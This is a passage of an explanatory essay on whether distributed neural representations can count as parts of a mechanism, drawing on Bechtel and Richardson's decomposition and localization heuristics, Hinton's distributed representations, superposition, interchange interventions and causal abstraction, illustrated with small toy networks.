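# Distributed neural representations and the demand that mechanisms have localizable parts

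## Mechanisms, activations and distributed representations

In the philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the parts of the system that produces it, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Philosophers developed this idea mainly from biological cases, where the parts are organs, cells and molecules, and where identifying a part usually includes locating it. Artificial neural networks fit this idea badly, because a network often represents a single quantity across many neurons and uses the same neurons to represent other quantities at the same time. It is not obvious that such a representation can be a part of a mechanism.

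### What a mechanism is

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) gives one of the three definitions of a mechanism that philosophers cite most often, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing ones. The paper illustrates this with the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. One cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the other cell, changing that cell's voltage. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding.

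Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, the operations those parts carry out and the way the whole is organized. They worry that talk of start and finish keeps attention on linear sequences, even though a mechanism inside a larger one continually responds to its surroundings. The two accounts agree that the basic ingredients of a mechanism are things, what they do and how they are arranged.

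Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the heart as a simple example of a mechanism. Its four chambers contract and relax, pushing the blood, a passive part, from one place to the next, while its four valves stop the blood from flowing backwards. The pumping depends on the spatial order of the parts (atrium, valve, ventricle, valve, artery) and on timing. On their account, a component is a part that figures in producing the phenomenon of interest, so a surgical clip left in the heart wall is not a component of the pump. Philosophers use "decomposition" for dividing the pumping into operations or the heart into chambers and valves, and "localization" for assigning an operation to a part, such as the blocking of backflow to the valves.

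Neither definition contains the word "location", but the accompanying commentary discusses it in two ways. First, Machamer and colleagues remark that entities often have to be in the right place for a mechanism to work. For example, two neurons must be close together for a neurotransmitter to pass between them. Bechtel and Abrahamsen similarly compare a mechanism to a factory, in which different operations happen in different places, sometimes to keep them apart and sometimes to bring them together. Second, Machamer and colleagues write that entities are traditionally identified and told apart by their properties and their location in space and time. Shared neurons make it hard to count entities this way. Machamer and colleagues qualify both points ("often", "traditionally"), and they drew their account from molecular biology and neurobiology, leaving open whether it extends to cognitive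 mechanisms.

### A layer's activity as a point in a space

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons by analogy, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, by taking a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below and then, in most networks, applying a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. For a given input, the activations in a layer of *n* neurons form a vector of *n* numbers. This vector specifies a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron.

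A graph can show the activations of a layer with two neurons, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. If neuron 1 has activation 1 and neuron 2 has activation 3, the layer is at the point (1, 3). A direction is an arrow from the origin. The arrow (1, 0) corresponds to neuron 1 rising while neuron 2 stays constant. The arrow (1, 1) corresponds to both neurons rising by the same amount, and (−1, 1) corresponds to neuron 1 falling by as much as neuron 2 rises.

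A subspace is a set of points that is closed under addition and scaling, meaning that adding any two of its points, or multiplying one by any number, gives another point in the set. On graph paper, the subspaces are the origin alone, every straight line through the origin, and the whole sheet. With three neurons, planes through the origin are also subspaces, and a layer of a thousand neurons has subspaces of every dimension up to a thousand. A subspace need not line up with any neuron's axis.

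Rotation keeps the point where it is and turns the axes. Turn them by 45 degrees, and the new coordinates of a point (*h*₁, *h*₂) are

*u* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2.

The point (1, 3) becomes roughly (2.83, 1.41). Its distance from the origin is unchanged (1² + 3² and 2.83² + 1.41² both equal 10, up to rounding), and the rotation loses no information, because turning the axes back recovers the old numbers exactly. But each new coordinate combines the activations of both neurons.

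### Three arrangements that share one name

Suppose a small network computes the admission price for a group of visitors, at 10 per adult and 5 per child. A middle layer encodes two variables, the number of adults *a* and the number of children *c*. The layer could encode them in at least three ways.

The simplest way to represent variables in a network is to give each one its own neuron, so that neuron 1 has activation *a* and neuron 2 has activation *c*. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a scheme with one unit for each thing it represents a local representation, and observe that it is easy to understand because the structure of the hardware mirrors the structure of the knowledge.

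The layer could instead dedicate a group of neurons to each variable. In a layer of six neurons, for example, neurons 1, 4 and 6 could respond to adults, with one active if there is at least one adult, another if there are at least two, and the last if there are three. The number of active neurons in this group is then the number of adults. Neurons 2, 3 and 5 do the same for children. Each variable now has a distributed representation, since several neurons carry it jointly, but we can still identify which neurons represent adults. These neurons have a location even though they are not adjacent, just as the islets that make insulin have a location even though they are scattered through the pancreas.

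The arrangement that causes the difficulty is the one with shared neurons. Go back to two neurons and set

*h*₁ = *a* − *c* and *h*₂ = *a* + *c*.

A party of two adults and one child gives the layer's two neurons the activations (1, 3). Adding an adult moves this point diagonally, by (1, 1), and adding a child moves it along the other diagonal, by (−1, 1). Both counts can be recovered from the activations, since half their sum is the number of adults and half their difference is the number of children. But each neuron's activation depends on both counts, so no way of dividing up the neurons gives each variable its own.

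One can distinguish the three arrangements by listing, for each variable, the neurons whose activation changes when only that variable changes. With dedicated neurons, each list has one entry and no two lists overlap. With dedicated groups, the lists are longer but still don't overlap, so one can sort the variables by location. With shared neurons, the lists overlap partly or completely, so sharing is a matter of degree. In the ticket network, the lists are identical.

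Much of the confusion about the word "distributed" comes from treating these arrangements as the same. Hinton and colleagues' definition has two conditions: many units take part in representing each thing, and each unit takes part in representing many things. Dedicated groups meet only the first. The philosopher Tim van Gelder separated the two conditions in a 1991 survey. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he found that some researchers meant only that a representation is extended, in that it uses many units for each item. Extension is enough to provide resistance to damage, since losing one unit out of many does little harm. But it isn't special to neural networks, since a mental image laid out across a stretch of visual cortex is extended too. Van Gelder wanted a stronger notion, on which two contents count as distributed only if the same resources represent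 both. His doctoral dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), had described this as "multiple contents represented over the same space", with a single point standing for many contents at once. The point (1, 3) in the ticket network, which stands for two adults and one child together, is a small example.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky belongs on the same side. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, he encodes symbols as patterns over many abstract neurons, and each neuron contributes to several symbols. He had already discussed how a network's neurons relate to its patterns in a chapter for Rumelhart and McClelland's (1986) two edited volumes, which also include Hinton and colleagues' chapter.

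Much of what Hinton and colleagues describe in their chapter is compatible with localization. In their scheme, a network that stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions has one module for the agent and another for the patient. "Chimpanzee" and "gorilla" are different patterns over the same neurons of the agent module, but they are alternative values of a single variable, the agent, which has its own group of neurons. Hinton and colleagues themselves say that their scheme localizes the role. They also deny any conflict with the evidence for localization of function in the brain, because the distributed patterns sit inside localized modules and are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

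Their account of coarse coding is different. Suppose a layer has to represent the position of a dot on a plane with units that are either on or off. One could dedicate one group of units to the horizontal coordinate and another to the vertical one, but when two dots appear together, the activity doesn't show which horizontal value goes with which vertical value. One could instead give every small cell of the plane its own unit, but this takes many units, because accuracy grows only with the square root of their number. In coarse coding, each unit covers a large disc that overlaps with others, and is on whenever the dot is inside its disc, so every unit depends on both coordinates.

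Large discs are more accurate than small ones. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern of activity changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a disc, and the number of edges in its path grows with the number of discs *n* and their radius *r*. The accuracy is therefore proportional to *nr*, and for a feature with *k* continuous parameters it is proportional to *nr*ᵏ⁻¹. With six parameters, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. But if several dots fall within one disc, the pattern no longer separates them, and neighbouring positions inevitably have similar effects on later processing. Still, the calculation gives a reason for a network to share neurons between variables even when it could have used separate neurons for each.

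Hinton and colleagues state the consequence for location most bluntly when they turn from activity to memory. A network stores an item by making small changes to many connection strengths, and each connection helps to store many items. So they write that it is "impossible to point to a particular place" that holds a given memory.

### More features than dimensions

In the ticket network, the two variables lie along perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional layer. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations* (an informal note, not the 1986 chapter), mentions this kind of case only to set it aside. Olah writes that a rotated version of a local representation is distributed in a trivial sense, since the rotation preserves its geometry. That is reasonable for measuring how much a layer can hold, but the rotation matters for locating a part because it determines whether each variable has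 its own neuron.

Olah is more interested in superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature, in this literature, is roughly a property of the input that the network represents.) The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, for example, a third direction cannot be perpendicular to both of the first two. Three features could instead be represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring the activity along its arrow correctly gives 1, but measuring along either of the others gives −½ instead of 0. A nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero removes this error. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, measuring along either of their arrows gives ½ instead of 1, and the nonlinearity does not correct this.

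This is why superposition works best with sparse features, which are absent most of the time and seldom occur together. Olah explains the limit by counting states. A layer of *m* on-off neurons has 2ᵐ joint states. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ states, so *n* can be no larger than *m*. If no two features occur together, each joint state can stand for a separate item, so the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ items. Four neurons can thus give each of sixteen coloured shapes its own pattern, but a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of the four generally cannot pick out all the red ones, or all the squares. Real networks can fall between these extremes, with features that combine a little.

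Superposition always involves shared neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But neurons can be shared without superposition, as the ticket network shows. Van Gelder uses "superposition" for any sharing of resources, which can cause confusion, and "overlapping representations" is a safer name for what he had in mind. The distinction matters for identifying parts, because activity along one of two perpendicular directions can be changed without changing the reading along the other, whereas in superposition a change along one direction disturbs the readings along others.

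### Changing one variable at a time

An intervention sets some quantity in a system from outside, overriding its normal causes, and lets everything downstream run as usual. Interventions can distinguish causes from correlates, which observation alone often fails to do. They are easy to perform in an artificial network because the experimenter can stop the computation at a layer, overwrite some of the activations and let the computation continue.

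The crudest intervention is to silence a neuron. LibreTexts describes a 2005 study in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem, worked out how local the function of each of its 16 hidden units was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing a more local unit caused a more severe and specific fault. Silencing is much less informative when neurons are shared. In the ticket network, the output neuron computes the price as 2.5*h*₁ + 7.5*h*₂, which is the same as 10*a* + 5*c*. Silencing neuron 2 for the party of two adults and one child changes the activations to (1, 0). The network then charges 2.5, and these activations correspond to an impossible party of half an adult and minus half a child.

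An interchange intervention is less disruptive because it replaces activity with other activity that the network itself has produced. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations. The experimenter then runs it on a second input, the base, and partway through overwrites some of the activations with the corresponding ones from the source run. If the overwritten part carries the number of adults, the network should output the price for the source's number of adults and the base's number of children.

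Suppose the base is a party of two adults and one child, at (1, 3), and the source is a party of six adults and three children, at (3, 9). Exchanging only the adults should give a party of six adults and one child, and a price of 65.

| What the experimenter exchanges | Activations afterwards | Adults | Children | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| neuron 1 | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 | 30 |
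| neuron 2 | (1, 9) | 5 | 4 | 70 |
| both neurons | (3, 9) | 6 | 3 | 75 |
| the component along (1, 1) | (5, 7) | 6 | 1 | 65 |

No choice of neurons gives 65. To get it, the experimenter has to add the source's component along the adults' diagonal, 6 × (1, 1), to the base's component along the children's diagonal, 1 × (−1, 1). The result, (5, 7), is the layer's activation for a real party of six adults and one child, although neither neuron had its new value in either run. The builder of a toy network knows the right diagonals beforehand, but in a trained network they have to be found, for example with distributed alignment search, which learns them by gradient descent.

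So an experimenter can change the number of adults without changing the number of children, or the reverse, much as a surgeon can replace one heart valve and leave the others. But the surgeon can also say where the valve is and where it stops, whereas the two diagonals involve the same two neurons. This raises the question of whether two variables that occupy the same neurons are two parts or one.

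## What Bechtel and Richardson's heuristics require

Whether two variables on the same neurons count as two parts depends on what mechanists require of a part. An early and influential answer comes from Bechtel and Richardson's book on how scientists discover mechanisms, *Discovering Complexity* (1993). *Discovering Complexity* studies two heuristics, decomposition and localization, through cases from cell biology, genetics and brain science. It distinguishes functional decomposition, into tasks, from structural decomposition, into physical pieces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several older strands of work on mechanisms began to form one perspective with this book.

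### Why scientists assume that systems come apart

The book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, treats research as a search through far too many possible explanations to examine them all. A chess game of 60 moves, with 30 legal options at each, can go in roughly 10⁸⁸ ways. Chess players examine a few lines of play and assume the rest are not worth examining, and scientists have to do something similar.

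An example from genetics shows how much an assumption of independence can simplify a problem. Suppose a geneticist wants to predict the makeup of a population from *n* genes with *a* variants each. If the genes pass to offspring independently, the geneticist can treat each gene as a separate problem and needs *n*(*a* − 1) numbers. If the genes are linked, the geneticist has to follow every combination of variants, which takes *a*ⁿ − 1 numbers. For six genes with five variants each, that is 24 numbers if the genes are independent and 15,624 if they are linked.

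Decomposition is a working assumption that a few tasks, interacting little, together produce the behaviour in question. Bechtel and Richardson say that this may be false, and that one can only find out by trying it and seeing how closely the result fits. They also think that a heuristic fails systematically, on just those systems that violate its simplifying assumption. Researchers can therefore learn about a system from a failure, often more than they would from a success.

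Bechtel and Richardson's heuristics are strategies for finding a mechanism, which is different from defining what a mechanism is, and they sometimes fail. On Bechtel and Richardson's account, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts and their organization and shows how the system's behaviour follows from them. Some readers have confused the search strategy with the definition. For example, Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013), hold that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation.

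Researchers can begin with a system's parts or with its tasks. In the analytic strategy, they damage or stimulate one part and observe the effect on the whole. This easily misleads, and Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory: a radio may hum when someone removes a resistor, but the resistor is not a hum-suppressor. Silencing a neuron in the ticket network can lead to the same mistake. In the synthetic strategy, researchers guess which operations could produce the behaviour and then look for parts that perform them. The chemist Justus Liebig worked this way in 1842, when he inferred from the composition of food and waste that animals only break substances down. His model fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build up substances they need. Testing whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm is also synthetic, because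 the algorithm is a guess about the operations.

### How far a system has to come apart

Bechtel and Richardson take their account of what the heuristics assume from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

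His illustration, which Bechtel retells in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, is a building whose outer walls let no heat through and whose inner walls let a little through. Suppose two rooms are the same size. One has a warm half at 24 degrees and a cool half at 16, and the other has halves at 12 and 8. Within minutes the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 10, and we can predict this for each room without considering the other. Over the following hours both rooms drift towards 15. To predict that drift we need only each room's average temperature, since it no longer matters which half was warm.

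Systems vary in how easily they can be decomposed. At one extreme are aggregates, whose behaviour is the sum of what their parts do. Bechtel doesn't count a fully decomposable system as a mechanism, because its components do not cooperate. At the other extreme are integrated systems, in which the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does, such as through feedback. Bechtel and Richardson's heuristics assume that a system is at least nearly decomposable. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt proposed measuring near-decomposability by comparing the strength of interactions within subsystems to the strength of interactions between them. Bechtel and Richardson suggest that such a measure would estimate how far a model built by decomposition is likely to go wrong.

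Simon argued that most natural systems would be easy to decompose. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 pieces each and are interrupted about once in every 100 steps. An unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. One watchmaker has to place all 1,000 pieces without interruption, and succeeds about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99^1000). The other first builds stable units of ten pieces, and finishes a given unit about 90 percent of the time. Simon reasoned that evolution should likewise favour organisms built from stable subassemblies.

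This argument concerns how systems begin, and Bechtel and Richardson object that it does not show that systems stay decomposable. Once pieces work together, they can specialize and come to depend on each other. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live alone. Bechtel adds that such mergers are uncommon. More often, an existing part is duplicated and the copies diverge, so the parts were never independent.

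There is a further complication, which matters for rotated subspaces. Whether a system is nearly decomposable depends on which variables one uses to describe it. Take the two rooms again, with temperatures *T*₁ and *T*₂, and replace the wall between them with a thin curtain. Heat now crosses quickly, at a rate proportional to the difference in temperature:

d*T*₁/d*t* = −*k*(*T*₁ − *T*₂) and d*T*₂/d*t* = *k*(*T*₁ − *T*₂).

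With a large *k*, neither room is even roughly independent of the other. But describe the same building by its average temperature, *m* = (*T*₁ + *T*₂)/2, and the difference between the rooms, *d* = *T*₁ − *T*₂. Then

d*m*/d*t* = 0 and d*d*/d*t* = −2*kd*.

The average temperature stays constant, the difference decays at its own rate, and neither affects the other. Apart from scaling, this change of variables is the 45-degree rotation from the ticket network. In the new variables the building is perfectly decomposable, no matter how thin the curtain is. This depends on the equations being linear. If one of the rooms had a thermostat, the average and the difference would interact. Few people would call the average temperature a part of a building, so either independence is not enough to make something a part, or parts can be stranger than the usual examples suggest.

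### Fermentation, from one enzyme to a cycle

Bechtel and Richardson examine the "choice points" at which scientists who face the same evidence can go different ways. The book's table of contents, reproduced on AbeBooks, shows what kinds of choices these are. Researchers have to decide whether the cause of a behaviour lies in the system or in its surroundings, and then whether to credit one component, several, or none. The chapter "The Rejection of Mechanism" covers researchers who decline to look for a mechanism at all, including Pierre Flourens, who removed portions of pigeons' brains in the 1820s. Bechtel recounts that Flourens could distinguish the functions of the brain stem, cerebellum and cerebrum, but within the cerebrum the effect seemed to depend only on how much he removed. Flourens concluded that the cerebrum works as a whole. Later researchers, using other techniques, found specialized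 regions in it.

A chapter on alcoholic fermentation in yeast follows one line of research through three stages, which correspond to three kinds of localization.

The research starts with direct localization, which treats one component as responsible for the whole phenomenon. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that cell-free juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar. He attributed the process to a single enzyme, which he called zymase.

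Complex localization comes next. Saying that one enzyme turns sugar into alcohol leaves most of the chemistry unexplained, so biochemists broke the process into a series of smaller reactions and looked for the enzyme responsible for each. The resulting explanation has a functional decomposition (the reactions), a structural decomposition (the enzymes) and a match between them. It is also linear, since each reaction passes its product to the next. Bechtel and Richardson name Carl Neuberg and Torsten Thunberg among the early twentieth-century researchers who thought of metabolism this way.

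The last stage is an integrated system, in which the reactions are linked by coenzymes, small molecules that enzymes need as partners. In one of the middle reactions of fermentation, a coenzyme called NAD picks up hydrogen, which it gives up again in the last reaction, the one that produces alcohol. If the last reaction stops, the cell soon runs out of free NAD, and the middle reaction stops too. Another coenzyme, ATP, carries energy to wherever the cell is doing work. Using that energy converts ATP into a form that fermentation needs to continue, so a cell that does less work also breaks down less sugar. Each enzyme still has its own task, but how much it does depends on later reactions and on the rest of the cell. Bechtel and Richardson call the linear models "oversimplified in the extreme", though nobody would have known where to look for these feedback loops without them.

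Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, finds the same progression in research on language. In 1861 Paul Broca located articulate speech in one area of the frontal cortex, and many people took this to be the area for language in general. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. More recent models add extensive feedback among the areas.

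### What "localization" can mean

Calling an operation localized can mean at least three things: that it happens in a bounded place, that some identifiable component performs it (however researchers pick that component out), or that it is separable from other operations, so that one can study it by itself. These often go together in organs and brain areas, which is perhaps why Bechtel and Richardson do not always distinguish them, but different passages in their book support different meanings.

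Bechtel and Richardson's definition of localization does not require a part to occupy a bounded region, although their examples of direct localization, the back of the cerebrum for vision and the cell nucleus for the control of heredity, both do. They write that a part need not be "a spatially contiguous unit", and that "a functional unit may be distributed spatially within the system". Fermentation fits this definition, because an enzyme is a kind of molecule with many copies dispersed through the cell. Assigning a reaction to an enzyme identifies which molecules carry it out but gives very little information about where.

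The same passage supports the idea that researchers can identify a component in whatever way works. Bechtel and Richardson say that researchers can sometimes identify the physical part fairly directly. At other times they have only functional evidence that the part exists, such as the effects of selectively inhibiting its operation. But localization does commit a scientist to realism about the tasks, meaning that something in the system must perform each of them.

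Bechtel and Richardson word the separability requirement most strongly. They say localization presupposes a modular organization, with components that have "discrete intrinsic functions intelligible in isolation". A component should depend on the others only through its inputs and influence them only through its outputs.

In the ticket network, the count of adults has no bounded place of its own, since both neurons carry it, but the book doesn't require one. The count does well on separability, because an experimenter can exchange it without changing the count of children. An experimenter can also inhibit it selectively, by setting the activity along the adults' diagonal to zero. Bechtel and Richardson accept this sort of functional evidence, but it is harder to say whether the evidence points to a component. Their remark about spatial distribution fits a dedicated group of neurons, or the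 scattered copies of an enzyme, where the pieces of one part lie among the pieces of another but no piece belongs to both. It leaves open whether two parts can consist of the same pieces. The book's general description of a machine, as a composite of parts "each performing its own functions", suggests that Bechtel and Richardson were picturing parts that do not share material, although they don't make this a requirement. The opening chapters also offer no test, of the kind the philosopher Carl Craver later proposed, for when a piece belongs to the mechanism.

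### Networks without modules

The book discusses neural networks in chapter 9, "'Emergent' Phenomena in Interconnected Networks". According to AbeBooks's table of contents, the chapter opens with "Dispensing with Modules". It then covers the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson's analysis of the nervous system, parallel distributed processing (the approach of Rumelhart and McClelland's volumes) and distributed mechanisms that regulate genes. It closes with "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization".

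That title is a large concession. If there are such explanations, something can be a mechanism even though nobody can divide its behaviour into tasks and assign them to components. The two heuristics would then be one route to a mechanistic explanation among others. Mechanistic explanation would also not require modules, which, according to the second chapter, localization presupposes.

The word "functional" in the title suggests how the explanation could still be mechanistic, since it leaves structural decomposition possible. One can take a network apart into neurons and weighted connections, and say exactly what each neuron computes. That computation is much the same for every neuron, and it isn't a task like recognizing a word or counting adults. But the definition from chapter 2 requires only parts, their organization and an account of how the behaviour follows from the two, and all of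 these can be given for a network. Most of the explanation then lies in the organization, that is, in the pattern of connections. This would also fit "Emergent Mechanism", the title of the part of the book that contains the chapter.

On this view, a distributed representation is compatible with mechanistic explanation but is not a part of the mechanism. The neurons are the parts, and a pattern across them is something they jointly do. This position is consistent and has the advantage of keeping the ordinary notion of a part.

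However, it may give up functional decomposition too soon. In the ticket network, counting adults, counting children and working out the price are good subtasks, and an experimenter can interfere with either count separately. The only problem is matching them to neurons. Someone who knew only how individual neurons respond could easily conclude that the network had no functional decomposition, when it has one that doesn't line up with the structural one. How many real networks are like this is an empirical question, and some may well have no separable subtasks in any set of variables. But failing to localize a task in neurons shows only that no neuron performs it, and leaves open whether something else in the network does.

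When the book first appeared in 1993, most philosophers of science thought of explanation as derivation from laws, a model that Bechtel and Richardson found useless for their cases. By 2010 mechanisms had become a standard topic, and the second edition, published that year, added an introduction reviewing developments since 1993 in philosophy and in the sciences that build mechanistic models. In *Phenomena and Mechanisms*, Abrahamsen and Bechtel count connectionist networks as highly interactive mechanisms.

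### Regions that depend on one another

In his later work, Bechtel mostly defends localization, though in a weaker form. He argues against researchers who describe the brain as a dynamical system, with equations for how its overall state changes, and conclude that it has no parts with distinct jobs.

One of them, Tim van Gelder, uses the example of the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that turns with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve; when it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. A computer could regulate the speed through a list of separate steps, but van Gelder argues that the governor contains nothing that corresponds to them. Bechtel replies that the governor still has parts with different jobs, though not the jobs one would have listed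 before looking inside. The arms turn speed into an angle, and the linkage turns the angle into a valve setting. He concludes that the brain, too, may still decompose in some other way if a proposed algorithm has no counterpart in it, and the same applies to artificial networks.

Guy van Orden and colleagues object that localization requires fully isolated processing streams, whereas in the brain everything influences everything else. They particularly distrust inferring separate pathways from double dissociations, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another loses B but keeps A. Bechtel agrees that a double dissociation alone can't prove that there are separate pathways, because David Plaut and colleagues had built single connectionist networks that showed double dissociations when damaged. But he thinks van Orden overlooks the middle ground, where components interact but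 still do different things. Felleman and van Essen's map of the macaque visual system has 32 regions and around 300 connections, about a third of all possible connections, yet some regions respond to colour and others to shape or movement. Bechtel argues that saying what a component does requires only "first-order independence", which still allows other components to modulate it.

His artificial example is a system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991, with three networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond. They trained it to report either the identity of a letter or its position. The system came to use one network for identity and a simpler one for position, although nobody had assigned them these tasks. This shows that specialization can arise through learning, but each task ended up with a whole network to itself, so we learn nothing from it about variables that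 share neurons.

By 2012 Bechtel had a more definite picture of the middle ground, which uses two measures from the mathematics of networks. The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist. Four neighbours could have six links among them, so if three exist, the coefficient is one half. The characteristic path length is the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. A regular lattice, where only nearby nodes are linked, has high clustering but long paths, while a random network has short paths but little clustering. Watts and Strogatz showed in 1998 that replacing a few of a lattice's links with random ones makes the paths much shorter while barely reducing clustering. They called the result a small-world network. Sporns and Zwi later found both high clustering and short paths in published maps of connections in the cortex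 of macaques and cats.

Bechtel thinks the clusters make it reasonable to keep localizing, since their members can work together on one kind of information, but that localization can only be a start because of the short routes. A region's behaviour depends on activity elsewhere as well as on its own inputs and internal make-up. Lesions, recordings and stimulation all indicate that the visual area MT contributes to the perception of motion, but rhythms that originate in the thalamus, and that differ between alertness and drowsiness, modulate what it does. In one experiment, people pressed a button while in a brain scanner, and ongoing fluctuations in motor areas accounted for most of the variation in how hard they pressed. An investigator who averaged out those fluctuations as noise would have missed part of the explanation.

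This requires what Bechtel calls dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers still begin by assigning operations to parts as though the system were nearly decomposable. They then describe the parts and operations with variables, write equations for how these change, and add the influences that the first pass left out. Because the equations can include any dependency, the explanation need not follow the start-to-finish sequence that Machamer and colleagues' definition suggests. The parts and operations may change with context, but researchers can still refer to them, for instance as terms in the equations.

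Of the three meanings, Bechtel relaxes separability a good deal but keeps identifiable components, which in his examples are brain regions. He allows some activities to belong to a whole set of regions. The default network, a group of areas that are more active when a person is resting than when working on a task, seems to be involved in mind-wandering, and Bechtel does not assign mind-wandering to any one of them. He does, however, expect further research to find out what each region contributes. In the ticket network, by contrast, the two counts are cleanly separable but have no regions of their own. Bechtel's revised view is more permissive than the 1993 one because it permits interaction between parts that one can already tell apart. It was not designed for parts that occupy the same neurons, and only its use of equations makes room for them, since a variable in an equation can be a weighted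 sum over many neurons.

### The heuristics in deep learning

Two recent papers recommend this approach to researchers who study deep neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, complain that much research on explaining AI is piecemeal and never shows how a trained system works as a whole. They want researchers to adopt the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences instead, to uncover a system's functional organization. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes more specific steps, in which a researcher decomposes the network, localizes functions in its components, and then recomposes it by showing how the components together produce the behaviour.

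Neither proposal requires an operation to have a bounded place. Kästner and Crook are looking for functional organization, and for that it is enough to know which component does what. Rabiza's list of possible components includes neurons, layers and circuits, but also patterns of activation, which one could not point to on a diagram of the network. Treating a pattern as a component relies on the second meaning of localization, in which the component must perform the operation but researchers can pick it out in any way. It also assumes an answer to a question Bechtel and Richardson left open, because in most networks the neurons that carry one pattern also carry many others.

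## How causal abstraction matches a variable to a rotated subspace

In Bechtel and Richardson's synthetic strategy, researchers guess what operations a system performs and then look for the parts that perform them. The theory of causal abstraction makes this strategy exact for neural networks. The guess is an algorithm, and the theory defines when the algorithm is a correct but simplified description of what happens inside the network. Earlier versions of the theory required each variable in the algorithm to have its own neurons. Researchers have since dropped that requirement and now match variables to rotated subspaces.

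### Giving each variable its own neurons

A causal model is a set of variables. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Algorithms and neural networks both fit this definition. In a network, the variables are the neurons, and a neuron's mechanism is the weighted sum of its inputs followed by any nonlinearity. The simplest intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

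An alignment between the two models assigns each variable of the algorithm a set of neurons and an alignment map, which matches joint activations of those neurons to values of the variable. The sets can't be empty or overlap. Neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover set.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network they designed by hand. It takes two pairs of objects, coded as numbers *x*₁ to *x*₄, and determines whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The four neurons of its first hidden layer compute *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃, and replace negative results with zero. If the first two objects match, neurons 1 and 2 are both zero; otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The variable "the first pair matches"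 can therefore be matched to neurons 1 and 2, with equal activations counting as "true", and the corresponding variable for the second pair to neurons 3 and 4. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover set. The two variables are easy to locate because each has its own group of neurons.

The algorithm *A* is a constructive abstraction of the network *N* under such an alignment if interventions on the two always have matching effects:

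τ(Run(*N* with *i*)) = Run(*A* with ω(*i*)).

Here *i* is any intervention on the network that the alignment covers, τ converts states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and converting the result with τ must give the same values as converting the intervention with ω and running the algorithm under it.

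In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, the algorithm is a functional decomposition, the sets of neurons are a structural one, and the alignment localizes operations in parts. Causal abstraction adds a strict test, since a single mismatch refutes the localization. *Discovering Complexity* left open whether two operations can share a part, but in causal abstraction no two variables can share a neuron, because the sets cannot overlap.

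### Two neurons and a pair of tilted axes

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what goes wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe one that computes whether both of its inputs are true. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The hidden neurons have no nonlinearity:

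*h*₁ = *x*₁ cos 20° − *x*₂ sin 20° and *h*₂ = *x*₁ sin 20° + *x*₂ cos 20°.

The output is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8, and the network answers "true" if this is positive. It does so only when both inputs are 1:

| Input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

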